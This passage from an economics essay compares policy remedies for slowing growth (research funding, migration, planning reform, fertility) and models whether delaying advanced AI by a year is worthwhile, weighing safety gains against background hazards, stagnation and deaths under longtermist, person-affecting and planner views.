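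Governments could also draw a larger share of adults into research. In 2018 the world had about 1,400 researchers per million people, by UNESCO's count, while South Korea had about 8,000. If every country matched South Korea, the number of researchers would rise nearly sixfold. Research output would rise by less, because later recruits would probably add less than earlier ones. Other occupations would lose these workers, and the shift could happen only once.

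### Better research and bigger budgets

How funders pay for research may matter as much as how much they pay. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biologists at least five years of flexible money, tolerates early failure and judges people instead of projects. In the best-known comparison, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) matched its scientists with equally accomplished ones on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists published 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also had more flops, which is consistent with taking more risks. However, the institute chooses people it expects to do well, and matching can only partly correct for that.

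Sabrina Howell and colleagues studied the American Air Force after it began letting small firms propose their own ideas alongside its usual competitions on narrowly specified topics. They compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital and later defence contracts, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. Reforms like this cost almost nothing and could take effect within a few years, though nobody knows how much of the gains would remain if every funder adopted them.

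The case for spending more on public research rests on high estimated returns. Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), studied changes in American research budgets that were unrelated to the state of the economy. They estimated a return of 150 to 300 per cent on non-defence research, and found that productivity responded after 8 to 15 years. In medicine, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million from the National Institutes of Health led to 2.7 more patents by private firms.

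Such returns are compatible with a β of 3, because research can be an excellent investment and still do little to prevent an eventual standstill. The world spends a little over 2.5 per cent of its income on research. If doubling that sum doubled the number of researchers, technology would be nearly 3 per cent higher within three years of the new research taking effect, and the extra income would by then cover the yearly cost of the added research.

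More funding does not automatically mean more researchers, however. Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that much of any increase in American research spending went into higher pay for existing scientists, and that the usual estimates of its effect might therefore be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Funding and the supply of trained people have to rise together. Similarly, Fort and colleagues estimate that a firm that doubled its research would get only about 38 per cent more patents.

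Specialised AI can help the same number of people do more research. The leading example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a shape by experiment could take a year or more, and DeepMind has published predictions for over 200 million proteins. In a 2025 analysis, the Innovation Growth Lab found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures than similar colleagues, though some of the users may have been more ambitious to begin with.

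If working out protein shapes made up 2 per cent of all research costs and became free, the weak-links formula with σ at 0.3 implies that total research effort would rise by about 0.9 per cent. Ten tools of that size would add about 10 per cent. The formula leaves out whole new lines of research that a tool might make possible, so the gain could be larger. Evidence on the gains from such tools should also be treated with care. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper that credited AI with a 44 per cent rise in new materials at a large company, was for a time the most quoted estimate. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

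### Permits, competition and expiry dates

Planning reform has produced one of the clearest successes. In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building on about three quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips estimate that the change led to almost 22,000 extra building permits over five years, equal to about 4 per cent of the city's housing stock. In a later paper Greenaway-McGrevy found that after six years, rents for family homes were 26 to 33 per cent lower than they would have been without the reform, based on a comparison with other New Zealand cities. Critics think the method overstates the reform's effect by including some building that would have happened anyway. The reform cost the public almost nothing, and construction increased within about two years.

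California's attempt largely failed. A 2021 state law, SB 9, allowed owners to split a plot or build two homes on land where cities had permitted only one. The Terner Center, a housing research group at Berkeley, looked at 13 cities where the law seemed likely to matter and found fewer than 300 applications for new homes in the law's first year. Cities kept control over heights, fees and design. Anyone splitting a plot also had to promise to live there for three years, which kept out professional builders. Auckland changed the rules across most of the city at once, which left opponents much less to contest site by site.

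Planning reform could bring a considerable gain if it returned American construction to steady growth. But recovering the full 10 per cent of productivity in Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate would raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. The gain would equal about ten years of growth at 1 per cent and would probably take decades to achieve.

Akcigit and Ates blame much of the loss of dynamism on a slower spread of ideas between firms, which competition policy can address. In 1956 the American government settled a lawsuit against the Bell telephone company by making it license all its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler and colleagues found that inventions building on those patents rose by 17 per cent, mostly because of young and small companies. There was no similar rise in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut rivals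 out. The remedy was also slow, since the lawsuit took seven years.

Such reforms can fail in court. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor or starting one. It expected the ban to raise the number of new businesses by 2.7 per cent, or more than 8,500 a year. A court in Texas blocked the rule before it took effect, and the commission abandoned it in September 2025.

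Sunset clauses are the remedy that best fits Olson's theory. A law with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it, so the group that benefits has to win again every few years. Between 1976 and 1981, about 35 American states adopted laws that set expiry dates for their agencies, and roughly a third of those states later repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of time, and most agencies survived. The affected groups were usually the only ones who testified, since an expiry date doesn't change who is organised enough to influence the decision.

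### If AI stopped at today's level

Most firms have barely begun to use existing AI models. Even if development of more capable models stopped, wider use of the current ones would still bring years of gains, and several groups have estimated how large these might be.

| Source | What it assumes | Extra productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Gradual adoption of generative AI | 1.5% in total by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
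| OECD economists (2025) | Range of adoption scenarios for the G7 countries | 0.2 to 1.3 points a year for a decade |
| Anthropic (2025, revised 2026) | Existing models reach every suitable task within ten years | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year for a decade |

The last of these comes closest to a world in which the frontier has stopped advancing. Anthropic used a sample of conversations to estimate how much time its model Claude saved on each kind of task, then calculated the effect on the whole economy. Its first estimate was 1.8 points a year, which it lowered after allowing for tasks the model got wrong. Anthropic sells Claude, and the calculation relies partly on Claude's own estimates of how long a task would have taken a person. On the other hand, all three estimates are for models weaker than those of late 2026, so the gains from today's models could well be higher.

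An extra 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would leave productivity 10 to 13 per cent higher, but the extra growth would then stop. The Penn Wharton researchers find the same pattern, with the boost peaking in the early 2030s and almost disappearing once adoption is complete.

Existing models could also speed up research. The earlier weak-links calculation put the speed-up for Anthropic's own researchers at about 1.5 times. Few laboratories rely on software as much as Anthropic does, so that figure is too high for science as a whole. Even if all research permanently ran 1.5 times as fast, technology would end up only about 14 per cent higher with a constant population. In the Empty Planet scenario, growth would fall below 0.1 per cent after 127 years instead of 118.

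The number of copies of today's models could keep rising as computers got cheaper, even while the population shrank. But the number of people would still limit research as long as people had to do some of the essential tasks. It is uncertain how close current models are to removing that limit, because OpenAI's research agents have an uneven record.

### Which remedies delay stagnation and which could end it

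The table applies the remedies to the Empty Planet example, with β at 3, λ at 1, initial growth of 1 per cent and a population that would otherwise shrink by 1 per cent a year. Each row assumes that the remedy succeeds worldwide, takes effect at once and lasts.

| Remedy | Years until growth falls below 0.1% | Final income per person (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.59 |
| Existing AI makes research 1.5 times as fast | 127 | 1.77 |
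| Research effort doubles | 131 | 1.91 |
| Research effort quadruples, through talent, migration and funding | 139 | 2.35 |
| Fertility rises by 0.2 | 152 | 1.81 |
| Previous two rows combined with existing AI | 177 | 3.13 |
| Fertility returns to replacement | 300 | no ceiling |

A small, lasting rise in fertility delays near-zero growth for longer than quadrupling research does, because it slows the decline in every later generation. Quadrupling research, however, makes people richer in the end. Together, the remedies short of replacement fertility would delay near-zero growth by about sixty years and double the final level of income. Most of that delay relies on policies that governments have at least tried on a small scale.

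The ceiling remains unless fertility reaches replacement, and even at replacement, growth fades towards zero. Keeping growth at or above 0.1 per cent a year would require the population to grow by 0.3 per cent a year, or about 2.3 children per woman. Keeping today's 1 per cent would require more than five children per woman. Population could not grow for ever at either rate, so in this model no family policy can end stagnation for good. If β is nearer to one half, population growth of only 0.05 per cent a year would be enough to keep growth at 0.1 per cent.

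Political obstacles are hardest to avoid when reforming institutions. Homeowners who block new housing also vote on planning reform, and established companies can afford the longest lawsuits. Immigration needs the consent of voters who often oppose it. Larger research budgets and family benefits usually face no organised opposition, but in an ageing country they compete with pensions and health care, whose recipients vote in large numbers and would wait decades for any return on the new spending. Changes in how funders choose projects and how schools find talented children need approval from the fewest people. The Florida tests ended for lack of a small sum of money, not because anyone had campaigned against them.

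## Comparing the cost of a year's delay with the risk it removes

The last premise of the argument for haste is that the losses from delaying advanced AI outweigh the safety gained. Better research funding, migration and planning reform might reduce those losses, but whether waiting is worthwhile still depends on how fast the danger falls compared with what people lose in the meantime, as it does for the heart patient who could wait for a better surgeon. The comparison takes only a little arithmetic, but nobody has measured one of its main inputs.

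### A rule for one more year

Suppose people could build advanced AI now or a year from now, and that success would end both stagnation and the other threats to humanity's survival. The comparison uses these quantities:

- p is the chance that building advanced AI ends in catastrophe.
- h is the yearly hazard from everything else.
- s is the chance that a year's delay tips the world into stagnation.
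- a is the chance that the world never escapes such a stagnation.
- c is the share of value lost by arriving a year later, even if all goes well.

Count a good outcome today as 1. Building AI now is then worth 1 − p. If people wait, safety work lowers p by some amount Δ, but they also have to get through the year without a background catastrophe or a permanent stagnation. Waiting is worth

(1 − h) × (1 − s × a) × (1 − c) × (1 − p + Δ)

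When the yearly costs are small, this is larger than 1 − p if

Δ / (1 − p) > h + s × a + c

The left side is the proportional rise in the chance that AI goes well. Dividing by 1 − p matters because a background catastrophe only makes the outcome worse if AI would otherwise have gone well. If p is 50 per cent, half of the futures that a pandemic destroys would have been lost to AI anyway.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) leaves out this division and compares the two yearly changes directly. McAleese guesses that p starts at 50 per cent and falls by one point a year, and concludes that people should hurry if a year without advanced AI adds more than about 1 per cent to other existential risks. Including the division raises that threshold to about 2 per cent.

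The rule extends a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom describes as minimalist. Binder weighs only p against h, and the best time to build AI is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The rule gives the same answer when s and c are zero. The improvement is measured in proportion to the chance of success, not the risk. When p falls from 10 to 9.5 per cent, the risk shrinks by a twentieth, but the chance of success grows by only 0.56 per cent, which is the figure to compare with the hazard.

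### An illustration

The inputs in this example are all illustrative. Over the year, p falls from 10 to 9.5 per cent, so the gain from waiting is 0.56 per cent. With h at 0.02 per cent, s at 0.2 per cent, a at 5 per cent and c negligible, the loss from waiting is 0.02 per cent from background hazards and 0.01 per cent from stagnation, or 0.03 per cent in all. The gain is about 18 times the loss.

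If p fell by only 0.02 points in the year, the gain would be 0.022 per cent, less than the loss from waiting. People who agree on everything else can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much a year's delay reduces the risk.

The next table gives the fall in p that would just justify another year's wait, with s and a as before.

| Yearly background hazard (h) | Fall needed if p is 10% | Fall needed if p is 50% |
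|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.009 points | 0.005 points |
| 0.02% | 0.027 points | 0.015 points |
| 0.1% | 0.10 points | 0.06 points |
| 1% | 0.91 points | 0.51 points |

Published estimates of the hazard cover most of this range. At the top of the range, a year of safety work would have to remove almost a tenth of a 10 per cent risk to justify the delay. At the bottom, almost any progress would be enough.

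### How much stagnation would have to matter

Stagnation accounts for only a third of the cost of delay in the example, and that cost is small. With p falling from 10 to 9.5 per cent, s would have to be about 11 per cent a year for stagnation to change the conclusion. At that rate, a six-year delay would have a roughly even chance of leading to stagnation. The table repeats the calculation for other inputs, with p starting at 10 per cent and h at 0.02 per cent.

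| Fall in p over the year | Break-even s if a is 5% | Break-even s if a is 20% | Break-even s if a is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 44% | 11% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 points | 11% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 points | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| 0.02 points | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

The first two columns of break-even values cover the range that seemed reasonable for a, and the last assumes that stagnation is always permanent. Someone who believes that and thinks a year of safety work removes 0.1 percentage points of risk would refuse to wait even if s were as low as one in a thousand.

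Nobody has measured s, and there is no obvious way to do it. The world has never delayed advanced AI, and global growth did not depend on the technologies halted in the past, such as nuclear power in Italy. The 0.2 per cent in the example is a placeholder. The lack of a measurement weakens the calculation, but it weakens the case for haste at least as much as the case for delay, because the claim that delay would entrench stagnation depends on s being large.

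Stagnation also counts against a delay only to the extent that the delay makes it more likely. Suppose the chance that the world eventually stagnates is 30 per cent if people wait a year and 29.8 per cent if they do not. Then s, the risk added by the delay, is 0.2 percentage points, not 30. Falling fertility and harder discoveries may make the first number alarming, but they raise the second almost as much. A writer who lists the evidence for coming stagnation and attributes the whole risk to a pause therefore overstates the harm of pausing.

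A long ban is harder to reverse than a short one, so a constant s is too high for short delays and too low for very long ones. The chance that advanced AI itself causes a permanent standstill should be included in p.

Someone who is unsure how fast safety work reduces risk can use the average, because the rule is linear in Δ. If a fall of 0.5 points and a fall of 0.02 points are equally likely, the average is 0.26 points, which justifies a year's delay if the other inputs are unchanged. After the year, people would know more about which rate was right and could decide again.

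### Counting the whole future

The example set c to zero, which is close to what longtermists believe. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second's delay in settling the nearby galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, even if only biological humans count, but he still put safety ahead of speed because galaxies last for billions of years. If the future could last a billion years, c is one in a billion, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

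That figure counts only the lost time, but people would also have to survive a ten-million-year delay. If background hazards and stagnation together reduce the expected value of the future by 0.03 per cent a year, lowering p from 10 to 9 per cent justifies a delay of about 37 years, and removing the whole 10 per cent risk justifies at most 350 years. For a longtermist, the reasons to hurry therefore come almost entirely from background hazards (h) and stagnation (s × a).

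Matthew Barnett, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects to an earlier step in Bostrom's reasoning. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave the Earth empty, but AI systems that killed everyone would remain, and might build a civilisation and spread across the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but would not destroy the astronomical future on which Bostrom's calculation depends.

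The rule can take this into account. If an AI civilisation would achieve half the value of a human one, the gain from lowering p by half a point falls from 0.56 to 0.26 per cent, still well above the 0.03 per cent lost to a year's delay. The rule would stop favouring delay only if the AI civilisation would be worth at least 94 per cent as much as the human one. Barnett could reply that it might be, and he thinks it is confused to assume that only biological minds matter. But these systems would have been built badly enough to kill their makers, so it is hard to be that confident about what they would value.

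Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict effects over billions of years, and says nobody would accept a ruinous war because of such a forecast. This objection is stronger against precise estimates of the future's value than against the rule, which needs only the chances that humanity gets through the next few decades and the assumption that the future would be good on balance. A delay also has to lower the risk permanently. If it only postponed the same takeover by a year, Δ would be zero.

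### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom noted in a 2003 essay that someone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people have to live long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper quantifies this. It assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If the resulting medical advances added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

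These are thresholds for launching now rather than never, and they are much higher than the thresholds for launching now rather than next year. In Bostrom's timing model the yearly chance of death is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Another year's wait pays if

Δ > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

If p is 10 per cent, a year's delay would have to lower it by about 2.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is roughly eighty times the 0.027 points needed when the whole future counts, because c is now about 2.4 per cent instead of nearly zero.

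If the risk falls by a constant fraction each year, the model also gives the level of risk at which people should stop waiting. The table compares this level with the longtermist one, which uses the earlier cost of 0.03 per cent a year. In both cases p starts at 20 per cent.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Whole future: launch once p reaches | Wait | People alive today: launch once p reaches | Wait |
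|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 192 years | 69% | none |
| 5% | 0.6% | 69 years | 32% | none |
| 10% | 0.3% | 40 years | 19% | 8 months |
| 50% | 0.04% | 9 years | 3.4% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 0.01% | 3 years | 1.0% | 1.3 years |

The longest waits in the table are unrealistic, since s is unlikely to stay at 0.2 per cent for a century while population falls. The last column illustrates Bostrom's point that existing people should not wait long if safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done.

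He thinks risk will fall fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the safety work. A year's delay at that point could pass the test even if it would fail earlier or later. He therefore recommends moving fast at first and pausing briefly at the end.

Barnett reaches similar conclusions with rougher numbers. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 620 million over ten years, which is fewer than the "nearly a billion" that Barnett gives. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million deaths. On these figures, the one-year delay would save about thirteen lives for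 each one lost, while the ten-year delay would lose nearly eight for each one saved.

Bostrom's model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. It assumes that one existing person in 40 dies each year, which fits average remaining life expectancy, but the real figure is about one in 130, because most people are fairly young. With the real death rate, a fall in p of about 0.6 points would justify a year's wait, rather than 2.2 points. The higher figure becomes more accurate for long delays, as today's population ages.

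Someone who counts only existing people should treat any standstill longer than a lifetime as permanent, so for them a is effectively 100 per cent. Even so, with s at 0.2 per cent, stagnation adds only 0.2 points to a cost that is already about 2.4 per cent in Bostrom's model, nearly all of it from ordinary death.

The main objection to the view is that it treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Most people care whether their children have descendants and whether anything they value survives them. Someone who weighted the whole future and the lives of existing people equally, each measured as a share of what could be gained, would accept a year's delay only if it lowered p by about 1.1 percentage points. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom presents the paper as an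 analysis of one moral perspective, not as a complete case for any policy.

### Planners who weigh income against extinction

Economists usually ask what a benevolent planner would choose for a whole population, counting extra income as well as extra years of life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) assumes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. The highest risk the planner would accept depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

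| | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises growth to 10% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI raises growth to 10% and halves death rates | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| AI makes consumption infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare without limit, but when γ is 2, yearly welfare has a ceiling. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption, which is about right for the United States. With γ at 2, infinite consumption then raises yearly welfare by only a sixth, so it makes sense not to risk much for it. Longer lives do not run into this ceiling, so the planner accepts far more risk for better health than for higher income.

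Growiec and Prettner are much more cautious. With growth of 30 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent and γ at 1.5, their planner accepts AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. The limit falls to about 0.001 per cent with γ at 2 and rises to 45 per cent with γ at 1.

Growiec and Prettner's limits on acceptable risk are far lower than Jones's, largely because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at a very low level of consumption, and their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With γ at 1.5, people already enjoy more than 99 per cent of the highest possible welfare, and a year of life is worth about 430 times annual consumption. If it were worth six times annual consumption, as in Jones's calibration, the limit would be about 16 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent. Estimates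 of the value of life from people's actual choices are closer to Jones's figure, so the very low limits deserve little weight. But Growiec and Prettner are right that the answer is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and that the few people who decide may be less cautious than everyone else.

Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, these limits compare AI with never having it, not with having it later. Jones notes that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and that his calculation applies once it cannot be. The difference between the two comparisons is large in Growiec and Prettner's results. With γ at 1, their planner would accept a 45 per cent risk of extinction in return for AI, but would also give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk.

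Jones's numbers can also be used for a one-year comparison. The table sets p at 10 per cent. Its rows for planners and for existing people leave out h and stagnation, and including them would add less than 0.2 points.

| Whose losses count | Fall in p that justifies a year's wait |
|---|---|
| The whole future | 0.03 points |
| People alive today, in Bostrom's model | 2.2 points |
| People alive today, at the present death rate | 0.6 points |
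| Jones's planner, γ = 1, faster growth only | 0.55 points |
| Jones's planner, γ = 2, faster growth and half the death rate | 0.46 points |
| Jones's planner, γ = 2, faster growth only | would not launch at this risk |
| Growiec and Prettner's planner, γ = 1.5 | would not launch at this risk |

For planners who are willing to launch at all, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about half a percentage point. This is close to the figure for existing people in the third row and about twenty times what a longtermist would require. The half-point fall used as an illustration at the start is therefore near these planners' threshold, and a small change in the other inputs could decide whether they should delay.

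*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) also puts short pauses close to break-even. It assumes that AI brings 30 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction while it runs, and that a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raised welfare, by up to 3.3 per cent, only when the value of extra consumption fell slowly as consumption rose and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk by a tenth. In the other cases it lowered welfare, by around 0.4 per cent at worst. Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause, but it does not affect these figures.

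All these planners discount the future, and Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. But valuing the future more does not always make his planner more cautious. If AI halves death rates and the discount rate is almost zero, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. This happens because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. Birth rates are falling, so that result deserves little weight.

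The planner models also assume steady growth without AI, at 2 per cent in Jones's model and 1.75 per cent in Growiec and Prettner's. Growiec and Prettner concede in a footnote that ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could make growth slower. Assuming permanent stagnation instead raises their limit on acceptable risk only from 0.28 to 0.38 per cent, because people in their model have little left to gain. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and no health gains, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to about 12 per cent. Jones's planner would then accept a 10 per cent risk rather than live without AI for ever, but would still wait another year if that lowered the risk by 0.04 percentage points.
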